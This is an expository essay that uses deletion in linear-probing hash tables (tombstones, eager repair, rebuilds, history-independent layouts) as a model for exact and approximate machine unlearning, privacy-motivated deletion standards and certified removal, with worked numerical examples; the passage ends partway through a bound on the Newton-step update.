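# Tombstones and Rebuilds in Hash Tables as a Model for Approximate and Exact Machine Unlearning

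## Deleting from a hash table and deleting from a trained model

A hash table stores items in an array and finds each one by computing a position from the item itself. Machine unlearning is research on removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. An item added to a hash table or a training run changes more than the place where it went in, so a quick deletion tends to leave some of those changes behind, and a thorough one takes more work.

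Interest in unlearning comes largely from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to erase their personal data. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, point out that a model trained on a record retains information from it after the record is deleted from the database. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) already compares a model to a data structure, a dictionary with insert and remove operations. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, argue that unlearning, apart from its privacy motivation, is a question of data maintenance that computer scientists had studied before machine unlearning existed.

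### Linear probing

A hash table has an array of numbered slots and a hash function, which turns any key, such as a name or an account number, into the number of its home slot. The same key always gives the same home slot, so a program can start there when it looks up the key. There are usually far more possible keys than slots, so eventually two keys collide, meaning they have the same home slot.

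Linear probing handles a collision by putting the new item in the next free slot. Three IBM researchers, Gene Amdahl, Elaine McGraw and Arthur Samuel, invented it in 1954 while writing a program for the IBM 701. *Linear Probing Revisited* (Bender, Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2021) reports that it is still one of the fastest kinds of hash table in practice, because each operation touches only one small region of memory.

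To insert a key, the program starts at the key's home slot and moves right one slot at a time, wrapping from the last slot to the first, until it reaches an empty slot, where it puts the key. To look up a key, it follows the same path until it finds the key or an empty slot. An empty slot means the key is absent, because insertion would have put the key there. The method therefore requires that no empty slot lie between a key's home slot and the slot that holds the key.

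These walks get longer as the table fills. The load factor is the share of slots that hold keys. Bender and colleagues write it as 1 − 1/x, so x = 10 means the table is 90% full. Most tables have a maximum load factor, typically 70% to 90% according to The Go Blog's *Faster Go maps with Swiss Tables*, and move their contents to a larger array when they reach it.

Suppose a hash table has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and three keys arrive in the order A, B, C. A and B both have home slot 2, and C has home slot 3. A goes into slot 2. That slot is then full, so B goes into slot 3, which pushes C to slot 4. C never collided with A, but it is one slot to the right of where it would have been without A.

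Now suppose the program has to delete A. Simply emptying slot 2 breaks the table. A search for B starts at slot 2, finds it empty and reports that B is absent, although B is in slot 3. (A search for C still works, because it starts at slot 3.) If the program then inserts B again, the new copy goes into slot 2 and the table holds B twice. Jiménez and Martínez describe this failure in *On Deletions in Open Addressing Hashing* and note that it led some computer scientists to conclude that such tables were unsuitable for programs that need to delete items.

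### Tombstones, eager repair and rebuilds

The usual remedy is to leave the other entries in place and mark the slot with a tombstone, which means "deleted, keep going". A search passes over a tombstone as it would over a key that does not match, while an insertion can use the slot as if it were free. With a tombstone in slot 2, a search for B continues past slot 2 and finds B in slot 3.

Tombstones are in everyday use in Go (2024), a programming language developed at Google, in whose source code they behave like full slots that never match the key being looked up. Go divides the array into groups of eight slots and needs a tombstone only when the deleted key's group has no empty slot, because a search never continues past a group with an empty slot. When Go deletes an entry, it always clears the value, but it clears the key only if the key contains pointers to other memory. An integer key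 can therefore remain in the array, where no lookup will find it, until something overwrites it.

Eager repair does more work during the deletion. The program empties the slot, then checks the keys to its right one by one. If the gap lies on a key's search path, which runs from its home slot to its current slot, the program moves the key into the gap. This opens a new gap further along, and the program repeats the process from there until it reaches a slot that was already empty.

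In the example, deleting A opens a gap in slot 2. The next key is B, whose home slot is 2, so B moves there and leaves a gap in slot 3. The key after that is C, whose home slot is 3, so C moves there and leaves a gap in slot 4. Slot 5 is empty, so the repair ends. If C's home slot had been 4, C would have stayed in place, because a search for C would never have crossed slot 3.

| State of the table | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
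|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After inserting A, B and C | | | A | B | C | | | |
| After deleting A with a tombstone | | | † | B | C | | | |
| After deleting A by eager repair | | | B | C | | | | |
| If only B and C had ever arrived | | | B | C | | | | |

The last two rows are the same. Donald Knuth, who published the repair procedure as "Algorithm R", proved that for ordinary linear probing it always produces the table that would exist if the deleted key had never been inserted. Jiménez and Martínez extend the result to several variants of linear probing. They also analyze a simpler repair, which removes every key between the gap and the next empty slot and reinserts each one. It gives the same table as Knuth's procedure under most insertion rules, but not under the rule that lets a new key take an occupied slot and push the earlier key along, because reinsertion then reverses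 the order of keys that share a home slot.

A left its trace both in slot 2 and in the positions of B and C. A tombstone removes A from slot 2 but leaves B and C where A had pushed them. This displacement can outlast the tombstone. If a new key D with home slot 2 arrives, it can take the marked slot, and the array then holds D, B, C with no sign of a deletion. If A had never existed, B and C would have arrived first and the array would hold B, C, D.

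A rebuild removes all the tombstones at once, whether there is one or a thousand. The program creates a new array, inserts every live key into it and discards the old one. In the example, B goes to slot 2 and C to slot 3, the same result as eager repair. Bender and colleagues analyze tables that are rebuilt each time a fixed number of insertions has occurred. Go rebuilds a table when live keys and tombstones together exceed the load limit.

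Go also has a weaker procedure, which it tries first if tombstones fill at least a tenth of the table. This procedure traces the search path of every live key and removes the tombstones that no path needs, without moving any keys. The tombstone in slot 2 would remain, since the search for B has to cross it. According to a comment in the code, moving keys would work better, but it would interfere with programs that change a table while stepping through it, which Go allows. Tombstones persist in practice partly because other parts of a program may depend on keys staying put.

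Whether the program uses a tombstone, eager repair or a rebuild, a search for A fails and searches for B and C succeed. The methods differ in the array they leave behind and in how much work each deletion takes.

### What training does to a model

A model such as a neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of records, measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times with different batches. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as finding the weights that minimize the error on a finite dataset. After training, the model makes predictions from its weights without going back to the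 dataset.

Erasing a record from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Suppose a model has a single weight, which it always gives as its prediction, and the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The weight with the smallest squared error is their average, 5. Erasing the 9 from the file leaves the weight at 5. The weight also has no separate slot for the 9 that a program could empty.

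In a neural network the effect of a record spreads further. A record in an early batch shifts many weights a little, and every later step starts from the shifted weights, so other records produce slightly different corrections too. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term "cross-influence" for one consequence, the change in the chance of a correct prediction on one record when training includes or excludes another. The displacement of C by A is a similar effect on a small scale, but in a hash table one can see directly which record moved.

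### Retraining and exact unlearning

The direct way to delete a record from a model is to remove it from the dataset and retrain from scratch on the rest. In the small example, retraining on 2 and 4 gives a weight of 3. Mercuri and colleagues call this the naïve method because it is simple and correct, but slow and computationally intensive for a large model. Researchers use "forget set" for the records to delete and "retain set" for the rest.

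Retraining removes what the forget set contributed, which may be less than people expect. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of deleting two circles and one star from a dataset of shapes. The retrained model still recognizes the deleted circles because many other circles remain in the dataset, but it gets the star wrong because few stars are left. In a hash table, by contrast, a search for A after A is deleted should return "absent" whatever else the table holds.

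Exact unlearning produces the same result as retraining, either by retraining or by a shorter computation. The averaging model allows a shorter computation if the program has kept a count of the records. The program can multiply the old average by 3, subtract the deleted 9 and divide by 2, which gives (15 − 9) / 2 = 3, without reading the 2 or the 4. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) notes that at least some learning algorithms have deletion operations that are both practical and perfect in this sense.

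A definition that covers neural networks needs one more step, because retraining does not have a single result. Random choices set the initial weights and the order of the batches, and two training runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. So the definition compares probability distributions instead of individual models. Let D be the dataset, z the record to delete, A the training procedure and R the unlearning procedure. In the version that Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give, R is exact if for every dataset D and every record z in it

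R(D, A(D), z) =ᵈ A(D − z),

where =ᵈ means "has the same distribution as" and D − z is the dataset without the record. On the right is retraining. On the left is the update, which may use the old dataset, the old model and the record to delete. For any collection of possible models, the two procedures must have the same probability of ending up inside it.

This condition is stricter than requiring a model that retraining could have produced. Suppose retraining ends at one solution 70% of the time and at another 30% of the time. An update that always returned the first would fail, even though each result, taken alone, would look like an ordinary retrained model. If training involves no randomness, as with the average, the condition requires the update to produce the identical model, which eager repair also achieves for a table.

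*Making AI Forget You* also requires that whoever picks the record to delete do so independently of the trained model. People who ask for deletion after seeing what a model prints about them do not meet this condition, so the plain definition may give them a weaker guarantee than it seems to.

Published definitions also differ in what they compare. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, require the distributions of the weights to match. Mercuri and colleagues require the distribution of the model's output to match at each input. Matching weights guarantee matching outputs, but the reverse is not true. The table with the tombstone and the repaired table answer every search identically but have different arrays, so both would pass a test of outputs, but only the repaired table would pass a test of contents.

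### Approximate unlearning

Most work on neural networks aims for a weaker goal, approximate unlearning, which modifies the existing model with little computation to bring it close to a retrained model. In the general definition from Yoon and colleagues, one chooses a tolerance τ and a measure of distance between distributions, and the distance between the updated and retrained models must not exceed τ.

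The most common measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published results disclose about any one person. It has two parameters, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

Pr[updated model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

Pr[retrained model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[updated model in S] + δ

With both parameters at zero, the two distributions are equal and the unlearning is exact. If δ is zero, ε is 0.1, and retraining produces a model in some set S 20% of the time, the update must produce one in S between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. The resulting model therefore gives little evidence of which procedure produced it. Raising ε to 1 makes the guarantee much weaker, because the permitted range widens to about 7% to 54%.

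Many methods in use have no such bound. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists several kinds, including further training on the retained data, reversing recorded training updates, and suppressing the weights that seem to matter most for the forget set. Another common method is gradient ascent, which shifts the weights at each step to increase the error on the records to delete.

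The averaging model shows how two of these methods behave. The current weight is 5, and retraining would give 3. Further training on 2 and 4, with a step size of 0.1, closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, so the weight is about 3.21 after ten steps and keeps approaching 3 without reaching it. Gradient ascent on the deleted 9, with the same step size, moves the weight to 4.2, then 3.24, then 2.09, passing 3 between the second and third steps. Nothing in the procedure shows when to stop, because the error on the 9 rises both before and after the weight passes 3. The residual, which is the remaining difference between an approximate update and retraining, is 0.21 for the first method after ten steps and 0.24 for the second after two.

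An update can leave only a small residual in the weights and still fail the (ε, δ) condition. If retraining always gives 3 and the update always gives 3.24, anyone who can read the weight can tell which method produced it. Methods with a proven bound therefore usually add random noise, so that the distributions of retrained and updated weights overlap.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, aim more directly at the retrained model. They draw many small samples from a dataset and train a model on each sample twice, once with all its records and once with some removed. They then train a neural network to predict the second model's weights from the first model's weights and a summary of the data. Given a real deletion request, the network outputs new weights in a single pass. The approach suits models with few weights and a lot of training data, and its result is still only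 a prediction of what retraining would give.

### Masking

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change only the outputs, which is called masking. They can add a filter that blocks answers mentioning a person, or instruct the model not to discuss them. The item's influence no longer shows in the outputs but is still in the weights. In the averaging model, masking would mean keeping the weight at 5 and adding a wrapper that replies 3 to every request. Users would get the same answer as from a retrained model, but the 5 would still be readable in the model file.

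An operator can mask information in a language model simply by prompting it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes prompts that tell a capable model to pretend it does not know who Harry Potter is. This works best for well-known subjects. To hide an obscure person's address this way, the operator would have to put the address in the prompt, and the model might repeat it.

The border between masking and approximate unlearning is blurry. Training a model to answer "I don't know" changes the weights but may leave most of what the model learned from the deleted records in place. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* counts gradient ascent as approximate unlearning, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression, because making certain outputs less likely does not generally bring a model close to a retrained one. They want to reserve "unlearning" for methods that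 take retraining as their reference, and to judge a method by the guarantee it offers. Their test seems more useful, because the same code can leave a much larger residual in one model than in another.

### The proposed correspondences

Set side by side, the procedures suggest the following pairs.

| Hash table | Trained model | Proposed likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Tombstone | Masking, or a cheap approximate update | The item stops appearing in answers, while some of its effects on the stored contents remain |
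| Eager repair | Exact local update | A limited change gives the result that would exist if the item had never arrived |
| Rebuild | Retraining | A fresh start from the remaining items clears many deletions at once |

The first row has two candidates because neither fully matches a tombstone. Like a tombstone, masking leaves the stored contents in place, but a hash table with tombstones answers every search correctly, while a masking filter may block too much or too little. An approximate update changes the contents, and the updated model's answers are only close to those of a retrained model.

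The second row works for the averaging model, which has a formula, and for the hash table, where the deleted key could have affected entries only as far as the next empty slot. It is much less clear whether one record's influence on a neural network can be picked out in a similar way. The third row looks the most secure. Liu suggests that companies collect deletion requests and satisfy them all at the next scheduled retraining, much as a table lets tombstones build up until a rebuild. But the third row depends on the assumption that retraining without a record leaves no trace of it, and it doesn't show whether the drawbacks of waiting and of starting over are alike in the two cases.

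## The view that a model should look as if the deleted data had never been there

One strict standard for deletion compares the world after a deletion with one in which the data never arrived. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) calls this approach "leave no trace" and defines it for any organization that collects personal data, whether or not it trains a model.

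Erasing a file can leave evidence of it. If a server stores files one after another, the gap where a file used to be shows how large the file was. If the server also keeps each user's files together, the gap shows whose file it was.

Their definition therefore compares two versions of events. In the real world, a user sends data to a collector and later asks for its deletion, while everyone else goes on using the service. In the ideal world, the same user stays silent throughout. Garg and colleagues look at the collector's memory at the end, together with everything the other parties have seen. For any yes-or-no test T of that evidence, the definition requires

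| Pr[T answers yes in the real world] − Pr[T answers yes in the ideal world] | ≤ η,

where η is negligibly small. The definition assumes an honest collector, because a dishonest one could always keep a secret copy.

The comparison reveals traces that a search of the collector's memory would miss. Suppose a collector trains a model as soon as it has 1,000 records, and one user sends the 1,000th. The collector later deletes that record and updates the model exactly. The model's existence still shows that the user took part, because without the user there would be no model yet. Garg and colleagues have the collector choose the threshold at random, so that one record is unlikely to determine whether a model has been trained.

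If anyone can look up a record by its owner's name, someone may read it before it is deleted and remember it. In the storage service that Garg and colleagues design, the collector gives each user a random string when it stores a record, and a lookup fails without that string. The rest of the design depends on how the collector lays out its memory.

### Logical state and physical state

Cryptographers studied memory layout well before anyone asked for unlearning. In 2001, Naor and Teague's *Anti-persistence* pointed out that many data structures reveal more than their designers intended, as when word processors keep old versions of a document without the user's knowledge. Naor and Teague wanted data structures to have history independence, which means that memory reveals the current contents and nothing about how they came about.

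The definition distinguishes a data structure's logical state from its physical state. The logical state is the current content accessible through the structure's operations, which for a dictionary is the set of keys and their values. The physical state is what the memory contains, including the position of each key and any marks between keys.

Two sequences of operations, σ and σ′, are logically equivalent if they lead to the same logical state. "Insert A, insert B, insert C, delete A" is equivalent to "insert B, insert C". Write Impl(σ) for the physical state that a program reaches by carrying out σ on an empty structure, and Impl(σ, s) for the one it reaches from a starting state s. In the notation of *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, by Cohen, Smith, Swanberg and Vasudevan, the two forms of history independence that Naor and Teague defined are:

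Weak: if σ and σ′ are equivalent, then Impl(σ) =ᵈ Impl(σ′).

Strong: if σ and σ′ are equivalent, then Impl(σ, s) =ᵈ Impl(σ′, s) for every starting state s.

Weak history independence protects against someone who reads the memory once, and strong history independence against someone who reads it several times. A program that shuffles its keys into a new random order after every operation is weakly history independent, because a single reading shows only a random order. It is not strongly history independent, because inserting a key and deleting it between two readings usually changes the order, which would have stayed the same without those operations.

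Many programs make their random choices once, at the start, for example by picking a hash function. *History-Independent Concurrent Hash Tables* (Attiya, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2025) explains that for these programs, the strong form is equivalent to a simpler requirement that each logical state have exactly one physical state, called its canonical representation. A sorted list meets this requirement because the same names always give the same list, whatever order the program added them in and whatever names it deleted along the way. But keeping a list sorted is slow, since an update may have to move a large share of the entries.

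### What a tombstone gives away

A table with tombstones answers every lookup correctly but fails even the weak form. In the eight-slot example, anyone who reads the array can distinguish this history from one in which only B and C were inserted, because slot 2 holds a tombstone and B and C are displaced.

Cohen and colleagues note that the tombstone reveals the deleted key's hash value as well as the fact that a key was deleted. In the example, the reader can work out the hash value exactly. With tombstones, a slot that has held a key does not become empty again until the next rebuild. Slot 1 is empty, so it has held no key since the last rebuild, and no search can have continued past it. The key deleted from slot 2 must therefore have hashed to slot 2.

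A tombstone's position reveals little about the deleted key in a table of eight slots, but real tables are much larger. Suppose the array has a million slots, and someone who can read it also has the hash function and a list of 10,000 people who may have been customers. They can compute the home slot of everyone on the list. If the deleted customer is on it, there is about a 99% chance that nobody else listed has the same home slot, in which case the tombstone identifies the customer who asked to be forgotten.

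Garg and colleagues also discuss a looser standard that lets a collector remember that it deleted something, but not what it deleted. Tombstones fail this standard too, because if a different key had been deleted, the tombstone would probably have been in a different slot.

### Canonical layouts

Eager repair removes the tombstone and the displacement that A caused. But in ordinary linear probing the layout also depends on the order in which the remaining keys arrived, so the repaired table can still reveal something about them. Kaplan and colleagues note that history independence, unlike their own definition of unlearning, also requires that memory not depend on that order.

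To show the effect, we add another key, D, to the example. D, A and B have home slot 2, and C has home slot 3. The program inserts A first, then the others in some order, and then deletes A by eager repair. The table below gives the contents of slots 2, 3 and 4 after the deletion.

| Order of arrival after A | Ordinary linear probing | Robin Hood hashing |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | B, C, D | D, B, C |
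| B, D, C | B, D, C | D, B, C |
| D, B, C | D, B, C | D, B, C |
| D, C, B | D, C, B | D, B, C |

With ordinary linear probing, a reader who finds B, C, D knows that D came last, because otherwise D would have taken slot 2 or slot 3. In a table of hospital patients or voters, the order of arrival could itself be sensitive. A rebuild does not necessarily hide that order. If the program reads the old array from left to right and reinserts the keys with the same hash function, it reproduces the same layout.

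The right-hand column shows Robin Hood hashing, which replaces "first come, first served" with a fixed priority. When two keys compete for a slot, the one further from its home slot gets it. A fixed rule breaks ties, and in this example the later letter wins. To insert a key, the program starts at the key's home slot and compares the new key with the one already there. The key with lower priority moves one slot to the right, and the program repeats the comparison there until a key lands in an empty slot.

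With all four keys present, the layout is D, B, A, C in slots 2 to 5. To delete A, the program empties slot 4 and checks the next key. C is in slot 5 and its home is slot 3, so the program moves C back one slot. Slot 6 is empty, so the repair ends with D, B, C, the only layout this table can have for those three keys. The priority rule also shortens failed searches, because the program can stop as soon as it reaches a key with lower priority than the one it is looking for.

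*Quadratic Probing Revisited* (2026) extends the result beyond linear probing, proving that whatever path the keys follow through the array, the layout doesn't depend on insertion order under either Robin Hood ordering or the opposite rule, which favors keys closer to home. The proof treats insertion as a matching problem. Each key tries the slots along its path in turn, and each slot keeps the highest-priority key that has tried it. The final matching is the same regardless of the order in which the keys are inserted.

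A hash table can have a canonical layout and still be fast. *Strongly History-Independent Hashing with Applications* (Blelloch and Golovin, 2007) describes a strongly history-independent hash table that supports insertions and deletions in constant expected time, so the average work per operation does not grow with the number of keys. Searches take constant time even in the worst case, and memory use is proportional to the number of keys. Naor and Teague's earlier tables either were only weakly history independent or did not support deletion.

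Programmers have reasons other than privacy to want such a table. In *Phase-Concurrent Hash Tables for Determinism*, Shun and Blelloch use history independence so that a parallel program ends with the same table every time, regardless of timing.

The guarantee also takes more memory in parallel programs. Attiya and colleagues built a history-independent table that many processes can change at once, but each slot has to hold two keys and two extra bits instead of one key. Their guarantee applies only when no insertion or deletion is in progress. Hiding history at every moment, including halfway through a repair, would require an array with at least one slot for every possible key.

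### A model as a dictionary

Cohen and colleagues apply this definition to machine learning. The training set is the logical state, and the stored model is the physical state. Adding a record corresponds to inserting a key, and unlearning a record to removing one. Under this mapping, a model is history independent "if and only if it satisfies machine unlearning". They acknowledge that this statement leaves out technical details.

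To fill those in, they define a data type called Updatable ML. It stores a collection of labeled examples and has three operations: insert, delete and predict. The predict operation returns a model trained on the current collection. Let σ be the operations that people actually requested, and let s be everything the system stores afterwards, including the dataset, the weights and any notes it keeps to speed up later deletions. Let σ* be a tidied sequence with the same outcome. For instance, it may leave out every record that someone inserted and later deleted, and insert the rest in alphabetical order. Running σ* from scratch gives a state s*. The requirement is that

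(σ, s) and (σ, s*) are (ε, δ)-close.

The sequence σ appears on both sides because the observer may know every request. Even then, the stored state must give almost no evidence about whether the system processed that history or the tidied one.

Cohen and colleagues find that published definitions of unlearning are all versions of this requirement, and that each weakens it in at least one way. Several definitions assume that the system receives all its data in one batch, after which people can remove records but not add any. This leaves out most working services, where new users sign up while others leave.

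Many definitions also compare a single output and ignore the rest of the state. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a definition of exact unlearning that compares the distribution of the output model with that of retrained models. A system could meet this definition while keeping a copy of the deleted record elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues prefer to constrain the whole state because a collector that retains information can publish it later, even if nothing released so far depends on that information.

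Systems that handle a series of deletions are often designed to keep an internal model that differs from the published one. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes methods that add noise to a model before publishing it and prove that the published version is close to a retrained one. In one class of these methods, which the paper calls partially certified, the next deletion starts from the internal version, which lacks the noise and is not covered by the proof. In hash table terms, such a system publishes a clean copy of the array but keeps working on the original, which still contains tombstones.

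*Form and Function* (2026) instead compares the full state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns errors into changes to the weights. After unlearning, this state should be close to the one the same optimizer would have reached on the same sequence of events without the deleted ones. The remaining events keep their original order, so this standard corresponds to eager repair in ordinary linear probing. It requires removing the deleted record's effects but allows the state to depend on the order of the other records.

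Another common weakening is to fix the list of requests in advance. Cohen and colleagues show the problem with an artificial dictionary that prints a long random string when it starts. It secretly logs every later operation, but only if the first key inserted is that string. A list of requests written beforehand is vanishingly unlikely to trigger the log, so the dictionary passes the weaker test. A user who reads the string and inserts it first triggers the log every time. Fixing requests in advance makes no difference if the two distributions of the full state are identical, but it can matter a great deal for approximate guarantees.

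Some definitions are also one-sided. They don't allow any outcome to be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, but they allow the reverse. Cohen and colleagues believe that the algorithms in this literature satisfy the two-sided version anyway, and find that the algorithms often do more than the definitions require. The early deterministic methods, for example, are strongly history independent. None of the definitions covers how the training set itself is laid out in memory, so a company could update its model's weights perfectly and still keep a tombstone in the database that stores the training set.

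### Where models differ from tables

The formal link between dictionaries and models does not cover the quality of their answers, because history independence does not require correctness. Cohen and colleagues point out that a program that returns "nothing found" to every request satisfies it perfectly. A model whose weights are always zero would too. This omission does little harm for a hash table, because correctness has a simple test of its own. A lookup should find any key that is in the table and report any other key absent, and a table full of tombstones passes this test.

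A model has no equally clear test. Updatable ML largely leaves open how accurate the predict operation must be, partly because many machine learning methods have no worst-case guarantee. Approximate unlearning can also damage answers that have nothing to do with the deleted records. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) explains why methods that raise the error on the forget set do harm when that set is a random sample of the data. Such a sample is statistically like any other data from the same source, so making the model worse on it tends to make the model worse on new data too.

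This weakens the comparison between a tombstone and an approximate update. A programmer can postpone a rebuild without worrying about correctness, but an operator who postpones retraining has to keep checking the model's answers.

Training order is a further difficulty. A dictionary is a set of keys, so it makes sense to require a layout that doesn't depend on the order in which they arrived. But developers often train models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the final weights and behavior. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests gradient ascent on models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base language model, with the same stages in different orders, and finds that the effect of unlearning also depends on the order. A method that uses only the forget set cannot correct for this, and the operator often does not know the order.

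One response is to count the order as part of the logical state. Cohen and colleagues do this for a public bulletin board, whose contents they define as a list of posts in order of arrival. A model's logical state could likewise include which records belonged to which stage. Retraining would then repeat the stages without the deleted record, and their order would no longer need to be hidden. This seems reasonable for staged training, where the developer chooses the order deliberately. But it means "as if the data had never been there" has no single meaning for a model until someone decides what else to hold fixed.

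A developer can also give a model a canonical state directly by sorting the training data, fixing all the random choices and making every step of training repeatable. Each dataset then leads to one set of weights. This takes little compute for the averaging model. For a neural network, the only general way to reach the canonical weights after a deletion is to train again, whereas a deletion in a Robin Hood hash table usually requires moving only a few nearby keys.

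### Services in which users see each other's data

If deletion must leave no trace, a collector may not show one user's data to anyone else, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Alice posts on a public bulletin board, Bob reads the post, and Alice then deletes her account. In the ideal world, Alice never posted, so Bob never read her post. Bob has therefore seen different things in the real and ideal worlds, and no change to the board's memory can fix that. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no bulletin board or public phone directory can meet the standard, however carefully its operator deletes data.

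Garg and colleagues offer a conditional version for collectors that share data with partners. A small storage company may rent space from a larger one if it passes on deletion requests and the larger company carries them out properly. This follows the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies that have made data public to take reasonable steps to inform others processing it. The conditional version works for a contractor but not for Bob, because he has no deletion procedure.

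Godin and Lamontagne propose a different relaxation that lets a collector keep any information other parties have already seen. Cohen and colleagues object that this can make deletion meaningless. For example, a bulletin board that tracks which posts people have read could keep those posts forever.

Their own proposal, deletion-as-control, applies from the moment of deletion. After Alice's request, the collector's memory and future behavior must not depend on her data, except insofar as the data has already affected what other people did. The board has to remove her posts, but if Bob copied one into his own post, that copy may stay because it reached the board through him.

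The formal version again compares two runs. In the real run, the collector uses random choices R, deals with Alice and everyone else, and processes Alice's deletion. In the second run, Alice is absent, and the other users send exactly the messages they sent before, even where those messages quote her. A simulator, which is a procedure that exists only for the proof, picks random choices R′ for this second run. The collector satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if some simulator can always arrange that

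R′ is (ε, δ)-close to R, and

the collector's memory is the same in both runs with probability at least 1 − δ.

There must be a believable account of how the memory could have reached its current state without Alice. Cohen and colleagues prove that a history-independent collector meets this standard with the same ε and δ, as long as deleting a user undoes all of that user's operations. A bulletin board built on a history-independent data structure therefore meets it too.

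Cohen and colleagues also describe a collector that meets the standard while ignoring deletion requests. It starts with a random string of bits and, for each incoming message, flips the bits where the message has a 1. Suppose the string is 0110 and Alice sends 1010. The memory becomes 1100. When Alice asks for deletion, the collector does nothing, but it still satisfies the definition exactly. The memory could just as easily have started as 1100 with no message from Alice, so reading it reveals nothing about what she sent. Similarly, training with differential privacy can make it acceptable to ignore a deletion request because no single record has much effect on the model.

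History independence is the stricter standard, and the difference is clearest when many people request deletion. If everyone whose data went into a model does so, history independence requires a model about as useless as one trained on no data. Deletion-as-control can allow the operator to keep the useful model, because it protects each person separately. Cohen and colleagues argue that this suits privacy laws, which give individuals the right to erasure. They accept that deletion-as-control is the wrong standard if a company had no right to collect or use the data. In a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a remedy for such cases called algorithmic disgorgement, which is meant to leave the company no benefit from the data.

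## The view that cheap updates with occasional retraining are enough

A program can tolerate leftover tombstones because the next rebuild will clear them. History independence does not allow this, since someone might read the memory before the rebuild. Under a more permissive view of unlearning, a trace of the deleted data is acceptable as long as the operator hides it and retrains before it grows too large to hide.

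### Deleting now and retraining later

James Zou's group at Stanford proposed postponing retraining. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (Izzo, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast update for linear models, which multiply each feature of a record by a weight and add up the results. Zachary Izzo explains in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum* (2021) that the update removes most of what a model holds about a user and leaves retraining for a "later, more opportune time".

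For a linear model, a formula gives the prediction that a retrained model would make on a deleted record, without retraining. The program computes this prediction for each deleted record, then makes the smallest change to the weights that produces those predictions. The update time does not depend on the size of the dataset. With 3,000 features and one deleted record, the update was more than 3,000 times as fast as retraining, not counting preparation that the operator can do before any request arrives.

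In tests on artificial data with 1,500 features, about 90% of the distance between the original and retrained weights remained after the update. Izzo and colleagues argue that this distance is not the only thing that matters, because a person may mainly want the model to forget something distinctive. Their feature injection test adds an artificial feature that only the deleted records have and that predicts their labels perfectly. Retraining without those records brings the weight on this feature to zero. The update also removed the weight completely when they deleted 100 records from very sparse data, in which most features are zero, but it left 98% of the weight when they deleted five records from denser data.

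Izzo and colleagues study a single batch of deletions. They expect any approximate method to become less accurate as requests accumulate, but they give no rule for when the operator has to retrain.

### Why a small leftover weight gives a record away

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) supplies such a rule. Its standard, certified removal, requires the updated and retrained models to be (ε, δ)-close. The paper uses a simple example to show why nearly identical weights are not enough.

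In the example, record 1 has only feature 1 and the target value 1, record 2 has only feature 2 and the target value 2, and so on. If training starts with all weights at zero, or penalizes large weights, the seventh weight becomes nonzero only if record 7 is in the data. Suppose an approximate update shrinks that weight from about 7 to 0.001. The model's predictions then almost match those of a model retrained without record 7. But retraining would leave the weight at exactly zero, so anyone who finds 0.001 in the model file knows that record 7 was once in the data. A value of 0.000001 would reveal just as much. Something similar could happen in a text classifier with one weight per word, if only one customer used a particular word.

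Noise can hide the leftover weight if the noise is much larger than the weight. If random choices in training typically put the seventh weight anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, then a value of 0.001 is almost as likely without record 7 as with it.

### One Newton step

Guo and colleagues work with linear models such as logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum of a record's features into a probability. Training minimizes the loss

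L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where w is the list of weights, n is the number of records, and ℓ is the error on a record with features xᵢ and label yᵢ. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

At the trained weights w*, the pulls of all the records and the penalty balance, so the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Taking out one record upsets the balance. Let Δ be the slope which that record contributed, including its share of the penalty. Let H be the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss on the remaining records curves at w*. The update is

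w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

This is one step of Newton's method, which treats the loss as a parabola and moves to its lowest point. In the averaging model, the squared error on the deleted 9 has a slope of −8 at the weight 5, and the loss on 2 and 4 has a curvature of 4. The step gives 5 − 8/4 = 3, which matches the retrained weight exactly because squared error is a parabola.

In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses slightly. Guo and colleagues measure the miss by the gradient residual, which is the slope that remains at w⁻. It is zero only at the retrained model. If D′ is the dataset without the deleted record, they prove that

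‖∇L(w⁻; D′)‖ ≤ γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖² ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

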